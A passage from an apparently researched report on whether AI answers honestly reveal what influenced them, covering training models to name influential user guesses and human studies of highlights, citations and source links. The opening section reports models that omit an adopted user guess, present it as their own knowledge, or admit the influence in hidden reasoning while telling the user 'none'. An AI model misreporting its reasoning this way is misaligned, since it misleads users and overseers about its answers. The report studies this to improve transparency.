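2. It answers each question four times without the added information, and the removal test labels the information as influential or not.
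3. A program replaces only the last line. For influential information, the new line names the source and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". Otherwise it reads "none".
4. The model trains on its own reasoning and answer with the corrected line.

No one has to label anything. The researchers trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on 105 new questions with users' guesses.

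| Model | Balanced accuracy | Influential guesses omitted | Other guesses named | Balanced accuracy on the frontier models' questions, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 → 0.85 | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% | 0.79 |

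The scores in the last column can be compared with those of the frontier models, none of which scored above 0.66. These four small models were trained, while the frontier models were given only an instruction, so the comparison shows that small models can learn the skill but not that they are better suited to it.

The training labels account for the gain. When the researchers shuffled the labels among the examples, Qwen3-8B learned the format but scored 0.50. They also trained it to acknowledge the guess in its reasoning, which users often don't see. The reasoning then scored 0.74, while the final line stayed at 0.50. So a model can write in its reasoning that a guess is shaping the answer and still write "none" in the final line shown to the user.

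A much simpler rule is a stronger baseline. It needs no training and names the user's guess as an influence whenever the answer matches it. On the frontier models' questions, the rule scored 0.87 on the trained DeepSeek-Qwen model's answers, compared with 0.80 for the model itself, and 0.82 on the trained Llama-based model's answers, compared with 0.79. It works well because models seldom give the same wrong answer as the user unless the user's guess influenced them.

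But this rule can't distinguish dependence from agreement. Among answers that agree with the guess, it scores exactly 0.50. For such answers to the frontier models' questions, the trained models scored 0.69 to 0.75. That range is lower than 0.85 to 0.90, but it better measures what the line adds. The frontier models scored 0.50 to 0.66 on the same kind of cases.

### Where the trained models still go wrong

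Across six kinds of information, including users' guesses, the trained Qwen3-8B made 339 errors in 2,121 responses, about one in six. It omitted influential information 197 times and named information that had made no difference 142 times. Human reviewers examined 50 errors of each type.

In 32 of the 50 omissions, the model presented an adopted answer as its own knowledge. On the *Dallas* question, for example, its reasoning ended by declaring the user correct, but its final line read "none". In 48 of the 50 false attributions, the model would have given the answer anyway. On the Monopoly question, it said it would not have answered 32 without the user's guess, although it had given that answer all four times it was asked without the guess.

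Both kinds of error were more common when the model's answer was unstable. When all four answers generated without the information matched the original answer, the model wrongly named the information as an influence 16% of the time. When only three matched, the rate was 40%. The label for whether the information changed the answer is also least certain in these unstable cases.

The training made some reports less consistent. Qwen3-8B often drafts the line in its reasoning, and after training, the final version contradicted the draft in 26% of responses with a draft, up from 2% before. In one response, the model correctly named a tag in the question's metadata as the source in its draft, but wrote "none" in the final version that the user would see.

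What the model learned depends on the kinds of information in its training data. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 for question metadata and from 0.68 to 0.79 for users' claims to be experts, though its training data included neither. With different wording, the gains shrank to 0.04 and 0.08. Accuracy for notes in the system prompt barely improved, from 0.62 to 0.63. A version trained only on users' guesses got worse at reporting tool outputs, with accuracy falling from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to name either a guess or nothing.

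Prompts with two conflicting pieces of information were harder than prompts with one. The three models tested this way scored 0.75 to 0.79 with two pieces, up from 0.61 to 0.67 with one. When the influential piece was another AI's answer, the two Qwen models named it in only 8 to 9% of cases.

All these questions have one short answer, and the researchers knew in advance which answer each piece of information pointed to. Neither is true of a summary of a long report. The researchers also don't claim that the models introspect. A program that saw only the question and the guess could partly predict which of the answers that agreed with the guess depended on it, with an AUROC of 0.78. Adding the model's own line raised this to 0.87, so the line adds some information, but much of the prediction may rest on judging which questions are hard.

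### Asking again without the information

*Did the Model Use That?* warns that users may take "none" as proof that the model answered from its own knowledge, and recommends rerunning the model when the stakes are high. One extra answer without the guess reproduced the labels based on four answers with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, and no trained model came close to that. The figure is somewhat optimistic because the extra answer was one of the four.

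Anyone can run this check on a user's own guess by asking the question in a new conversation without the guess. Removing a system prompt, or a tool's output halfway through an agent's work, is harder to do without changing the task itself. The check also takes more answers as the amount of information grows. Testing two pieces separately took eight extra answers per question, and pieces that matter only in combination would need more.

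## Experiments with readers: what people do with highlights and source links

Measuring how a map affects readers takes experiments with people, because the effect depends on more than the map's accuracy. A map that is accurate about the model can still mislead someone who misreads its colours, and a poor map can help if it prompts someone to open the source and find a mistake.

### How people read coloured words

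Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed people sentences with words shaded in red, using deeper shades for words that had mattered more to a model. After each sentence, they asked people to rate how important one word had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. If people read such maps as designers intend, their ratings should depend only on the shade.

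In the first study, 50 crowdworkers each rated one word in each of 150 English review sentences. The researchers told them that a model had judged whether the reviews were positive or negative, but the highlight shades were random, so an effect of word length, for example, could not come from a model that relied on longer words. A second study repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, German sentences and a supposed fact-checking model. In a third, 60 people rated words in new English reviews, with shades based on Integrated Gradients scores.

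There were no correct ratings to compare against, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that treats each rating as a sum of smooth curves, one for each numerical factor, and adjusts for the habits of individual raters. If the curve for word length isn't flat, word length affects how people read the map. The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect.

| Factor | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, Integrated Gradients |
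|---|---|---|---|
| Shade | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
| Order in the experiment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the shade within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Positive or negative meaning | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Word frequency | No | No | Yes |
| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No |

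In the first study, the shade had by far the largest effect on ratings, so people do read the colours, but the other factors also raise or lower their ratings. English ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell, while German ratings levelled off at about 15 letters. Longer words have a larger coloured area, which readers may mistake for a deeper red.

People also judged a shade partly by comparing it with the others in the sentence. An interface can reserve full colour for large effects so that it doesn't highlight a word strongly in every map, but readers who compare shades may still treat the darkest of several pale words as important.

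Readers' own opinions also affected their ratings. They gave higher ratings to words with a strongly positive or negative meaning, as if they were partly rating how much each word would have mattered to them. One participant gave a full stop highlighted in red only a 3, writing that they couldn't see why it would be important. Readers may therefore discount an unexpected highlight even when the map is faithful, and unexpected highlights are often the ones a developer most needs to see.

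Schuff and colleagues tried two corrections to the shading in the third study. Each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary shading and 50 with each correction. The first correction replaced the shading with bars that were separate from the text and equally wide for every word. The second used the statistical model from the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, and adjusted the shades to compensate.

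The bars removed the effect of word length. The adjusted shades removed the drift in ratings during the experiment, but word length still distorted ratings just as much, in a different way. Most other effects remained under both, including the comparison with other shades in the sentence, which Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars to reduce.

### The colour of the next word

In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked 100 crowdworkers questions like how important "York" looks when it is pale and "New" is dark red. They used 150 sentences from Wikipedia and a supposed fact-checking model. Of the workers, 64 saw random scores and 36 saw SHAP values.

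In the experiment with random scores, readers' ratings of a medium-shaded word moved towards the level of the word to its left if the two formed a phrase, so a dark "New" made "York" seem more important. Neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect, so a dark one made the rated word seem less important. In the experiment with SHAP values, the effects within a phrase came from the word on the right instead. Designers cannot yet use these results to predict how a particular pair of words will look.

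Jacovi and colleagues also replicated the effects of word length and of order in the experiment, with both kinds of scores. They tested no correction, but they question whether interfaces should keep scoring single words. Colouring whole phrases, as CafGa allows, would at least spare readers from splitting "New York" in two.

In all these studies, people rated words and did nothing else with the map. The distortions are well established, but the studies don't show how often they would lead someone to a wrong decision.

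### Citations raise trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each participant saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. The citations were small numerals that showed a web address when the mouse passed over them.

ChatGPT wrote each answer before a program searched the web for related pages and attached links to the top results, so the cited pages could not have influenced the text. For some participants, the program replaced these links with random ones from other people's questions.

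Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random citations reduced that gain by 0.27, so trust was still about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none.

The paper's abstract goes further, stating that even random citations increased trust. But Ding and colleagues don't report a test that directly compares all the answers with random citations to those with none. They also analysed each person's ten ratings as if ten different people had given them, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. The safer conclusion is that readers trusted an answer more when it had relevant-looking citations, and that the first citation accounted for nearly all of the increase.

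Participants checked citations in about 10% of the answers that had any (193 of 1,976), counting any mouse movement over a citation as a check. Some of those movements may have been accidental. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least once. People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. The researchers see this as support for a theory that trusting someone means not monitoring them, so people check what they already doubt. Seeing an irrelevant web address could also lower trust, and the experiment can't separate these explanations because participants chose when to check.

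When people looked at random, irrelevant citations, their average trust was 7.55, slightly but not significantly below the 7.73 for answers without citations. Their ratings of later answers didn't fall noticeably either.

### Reliance on right and wrong answers

A rise in trust is welcome if the answers are right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether sources help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their experiment had 308 participants, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. The researchers wrote down their analysis plan in advance.

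Participants answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had got these questions right. A supposed AI system called Theta gave an answer alone or with a paragraph of supporting details (which the researchers call an explanation), three links to real and relevant pages, or both. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

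| Theta's answer | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

(With the answer alone, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions with surprising answers.)

Explanations made people follow Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them follow right answers more often and wrong ones less often, but even in the best case, more than two thirds of participants accepted the wrong answer.

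Which format is best depends on how often the AI is right. By these figures, when the system is right half the time, as in the experiment, people give correct final answers 52.6% of the time with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and an explanation. If the system were right 90% of the time and people behaved in the same way, they would be correct 69% of the time with sources alone and 74% with both. The two formats do equally well when the system is right about 57% of the time. Current systems are far more accurate than that on most factual questions, so including the explanation would usually lead to more correct answers.

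Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one in all four tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but didn't open any. Careful people may be more likely to open links, so the links may not account for the whole gap.

Changes in people's confidence did not match changes in their accuracy. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, even though 68% of those answers were wrong.

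A third cue, which did not depend on any link, was self-contradiction, found in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. The one about Brazil said yes, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People followed Theta in 70% of the cases with a contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one. Kim and colleagues did not insert the contradictions, though, so some of the gap may come from the three questions.

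### Finding errors in a summary

Some interfaces save readers the effort of opening a web page and searching it by taking them straight to the relevant passage. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) describes one built for summaries of medical notes. The interface shows the summary beside the note and marks the summary's claims in light blue. Moving the mouse over a claim highlights the matching passage in the note, and the links also work in the other direction.

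GPT-4 writes the summary, splits it into claims and then matches each claim to a passage. It makes these links in a separate step after writing the summary, so they may not reflect how it produced the text, as the researchers acknowledge. Medical experts checked 159 links and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong.

If a claim has no basis in the note, it may have no link, or the link may lead to a passage that contradicts it. In one example, the summary says the doctor requested more tests to monitor blood pressure, but the linked passage says the patient's high blood pressure is stable. Without the link, a patient might never have found that passage.

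The study analysed answers from 20 people with a median age of 60, most of them from a hospital's patient and family advisory council. Each person answered four questions about notes whose summaries contained mistakes that GPT-4 had actually made, and four about notes whose summaries experts had verified. They had the links for half of the questions in each group. Every question had five options, and an answer counted as right only if it included all the correct options and no others.

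With the faulty summaries, people answered correctly 12.5% of the time without links (5 of 40 answers) and 70% of the time with them (28 of 40). They also took less time with links, 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9. With the verified summaries, 75% of answers were correct without links and 90% with them, but this difference was not statistically significant. The links didn't change how confident people felt, so those who read a faulty summary without links were no less confident, even though most of their answers were wrong.

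This is the clearest evidence that source links can help people catch errors, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers wrote the questions so that a reader had to notice a disagreement between summary and note. People reading their own summaries have no such question to direct them to the faulty claim. The notes were also short, about 300 words, and readers could settle the errors by checking the note. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could make a reader trust a claim more than it deserves, but they did not measure this risk.

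### A similar interface, tested for usability

*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes a tool for doctors who have to read years of records about an unfamiliar patient. When the reader clicks any sentence in the tool's summary, the tool opens the source note, scrolls to one sentence and highlights it.

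A program chooses that sentence by its similarity to the summary sentence and labels the match "verified" if the similarity is at least 0.70 out of 1. "Verified" is too strong a word, because a similar sentence can still contradict the summary. The researchers set the threshold by having clinicians review matches, and they acknowledge that nobody has formally validated it.

Forty-six clinicians, including medical students, tried the tool on two invented patient records in sessions of about 30 minutes. They gave it a high score of 86.25 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. When asked how likely they were to recommend it, 22 gave a 9 or 10 and six gave 6 or less. They liked being able to check one surprising statement without losing their place, and that the text had no permanent citation marks.

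The study had no comparison condition and didn't measure how long people took to verify a statement or whether they noticed mistakes. All three authors hold shares in the company that developed the tool. Parambath and colleagues say the results can't show whether clinicians would find more errors with the tool. The results for Traceable Text suggest that they might, but that interface used a language model to choose its links, and the study of it used much shorter notes and a different group of readers.

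### Revising an answer with evidence for and against

Scientific answers often make several claims in one sentence, with a single citation at the end. The interface in Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025), *Attribution Gradients*, takes such a sentence apart in stages:

1. The reader clicks an icon beside a sentence, and the interface lists the separate claims in it.
2. Clicking a claim brings up short excerpts from the cited papers. Black excerpts support the claim and red ones contradict it. Grey and pink ones do the same by referring to some other paper.
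3. Clicking an excerpt opens the paper at that passage, with a note on how the passage relates to the claim.
4. For grey and pink excerpts, the reader can sometimes go on to excerpts from the other paper.

Twenty people at a US university, mostly doctoral and master's students, revised one paragraph of an AI-written answer with this interface and another paragraph with two existing tools, ChatDOC and Elicit. ChatDOC answers questions about papers loaded into it, and Elicit summarises the papers in a table. Both tools also link to passages, which makes the comparison demanding.

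A judge from outside the team, who didn't know which tool each person had used, graded the revisions from 1 to 5. The average was 3.65 with attribution gradients and 2.35 with the other tools, a difference of about one standard deviation. People also added more facts with attribution gradients, an average of 4.4 against 3.3. Five people added false information, all while using the other tools. People rarely corrected existing mistakes, and only did so when using attribution gradients, but the difference was not significant.

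With attribution gradients, people opened about 4.5 papers, compared with 1.3 with the other tools, and spent longer in each. They also copied less, pasting 9 passages word for word from excerpts, compared with 33 from ChatDOC's replies.

The links were surprisingly poor. The researchers checked 40 pairs of claims and excerpts from the study and judged only 52.5% of the excerpts relevant. In a stricter check on the first sentence of one answer, 10 of 61 excerpts were precise evidence of the kind the label indicated. Seven participants noticed wrong labels during the study, but nobody added false information because of them.

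Kambhamettu and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes less from accurate labels than from how the interface gets people to engage with the sources. That seems right for this task, and it supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that an explanation isn't necessarily accurate just because users perform better with it. The interface differed from the other tools in many ways at once, including having everything in one window, so the study can't show which feature helped most.

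### Less trust, the same amount of editing

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) also splits answers into claims, but it shows what an answer leaves out too. An ordinary map can't show an omission, because the answer has no text to link to. In PaperTrail, a language model extracts the claims from a set of papers in advance. When a user asks a question, the program extracts the claims from the answer and matches them with relevant claims from the papers. Claims that the answer includes appear on teal cards and claims that it omits on red ones. A bar shows what share of the relevant claims the answer covered.

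The participants were NASA researchers, who each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, one comparing four papers on Mars exploration and one defending a paper against likely criticism. They edited one draft with PaperTrail and the other with a simpler interface that showed the matching passage when they clicked a highlighted sentence. Both interfaces included a chatbot that answered questions about the papers, so the study compares two ways of showing sources.

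| Measure | Simpler interface | PaperTrail | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |
| Workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | No |

Trust fell moderately, by 0.44 standard deviations. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe a gap between trust and behaviour, because people trusted the model less but kept as much of its text. They suggest that learning a complicated interface in about 20 minutes may have left people little energy for rewriting.

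How much this gap means depends on their measure of reliance:

$$\text{Reliance} = 1 - \frac{\text{words inserted, deleted or replaced}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

The count leaves out common words such as "the". If someone replaces 40 of a draft's 160 remaining words, reliance is 0.75. If someone finds the one false number in the draft and corrects it, reliance is above 0.99, almost the same as if they had accepted the draft unchanged. The researchers acknowledge that the measure treats all edits alike, and no one graded the final texts. So with PaperTrail, people may have made the same number of edits but better or worse ones.

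The study didn't measure how often the chatbot's answers were wrong, so it is also unclear whether the lower trust was deserved. The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, for reasons such as rushing through without using the interface, entering gibberish or being put off by delays. Excluding them makes sense in a test of the interface, but people at work also rush, and they may rely on a draft more than the remaining 26 did.

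### Liking, trust, checking and better work

The table sorts the main results by what each study measured. A dash means that the study has no direct measure of that kind.

| Study | Liking | Trust or confidence | Checking | Catching errors | Quality of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, citations | – | Trust up 0.39 of 10 points | Mouse over a citation in 10% of answers | – | – |
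| Kim and colleagues, sources without explanation | Answers seemed better justified | Confidence up, even when wrong | A source opened in 28% of cases | Wrong answers accepted: 78% → 68% | – |
| Kambhamettu and colleagues, Traceable Text | All 20 would use it again | Confidence unchanged | – | Correct answers on faulty summaries: 12.5% → 70% | – |
| Parambath and colleagues, click-to-inspect | Usability 86 of 100 | Only comments | – | – | – |
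| Kambhamettu and colleagues, Attribution Gradients | Would use again: 4.40 against 3.75 of 5 | – | Papers opened: 4.5 against 1.3 | More corrections, not significant | Grade 3.65 against 2.35 of 5 |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues, PaperTrail | Usability lower | Trust down 0.54 of 7 points | More clicks, not significant | – | Amount of editing unchanged, quality not graded |

The measures in the columns don't rise and fall together. In one experiment, citations raised trust even though people left them unchecked in about 90% of answers. Traceable Text made people right far more often but no more confident. A company that measures only satisfaction, or only trust, could therefore choose the wrong design.

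The links in Traceable Text helped people avoid errors far more than the sources in Theta's answers did, probably in part because they took less effort to check. Kim and colleagues had Theta link to whole web pages, and most people didn't open them. In Traceable Text, the relevant line appeared when people moved the mouse, beside a note that was already open. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but an experiment could easily test the effect of effort by offering the same sources both ways.

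### Would a more faithful map help?

The source links in these interfaces show passages that support or resemble the text, but they don't measure whether those passages influenced it. Readers don't always make that distinction. In interviews before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine took its responses to be a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Two of the nine got this impression from the sources, and one said that a citation implies "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". Three other participants, all with a good knowledge of language models, firmly rejected the idea that ChatGPT could explain how it had reached an answer.

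None of these eight studies tests whether a more faithful map of influence leads to better-placed trust or better work, though three come close. Schuff and colleagues and Jacovi and colleagues used both random scores and scores from real attribution methods, but they asked participants only how important a word looked. Ding and colleagues compared relevant citations with random ones. This changed whether the cited page could support the answer, but the page had no influence on the answer in either case.

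The good results with mediocre links in *Attribution Gradients* may not carry over to maps of influence. Readers who open an irrelevant excerpt can see that it is irrelevant and move on. They can't spot errors in a map of influence this way, because reading a highlighted sentence doesn't show whether the model used it.

Researchers could test this with mistakes whose cause they know, such as when the assistant gave GPT-4's parameter count for GPT-4o. One group would see a map that passes a removal test, a second would see the same number of highlights on randomly chosen sentences, and a third would see the passages that best support the answer. Each group would have to find the sentence that caused the mistake and change the prompt so that the model answers correctly. If the first group did no better than the second, the extra computation needed for a faithful map would be hard to justify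 for correcting mistakes.
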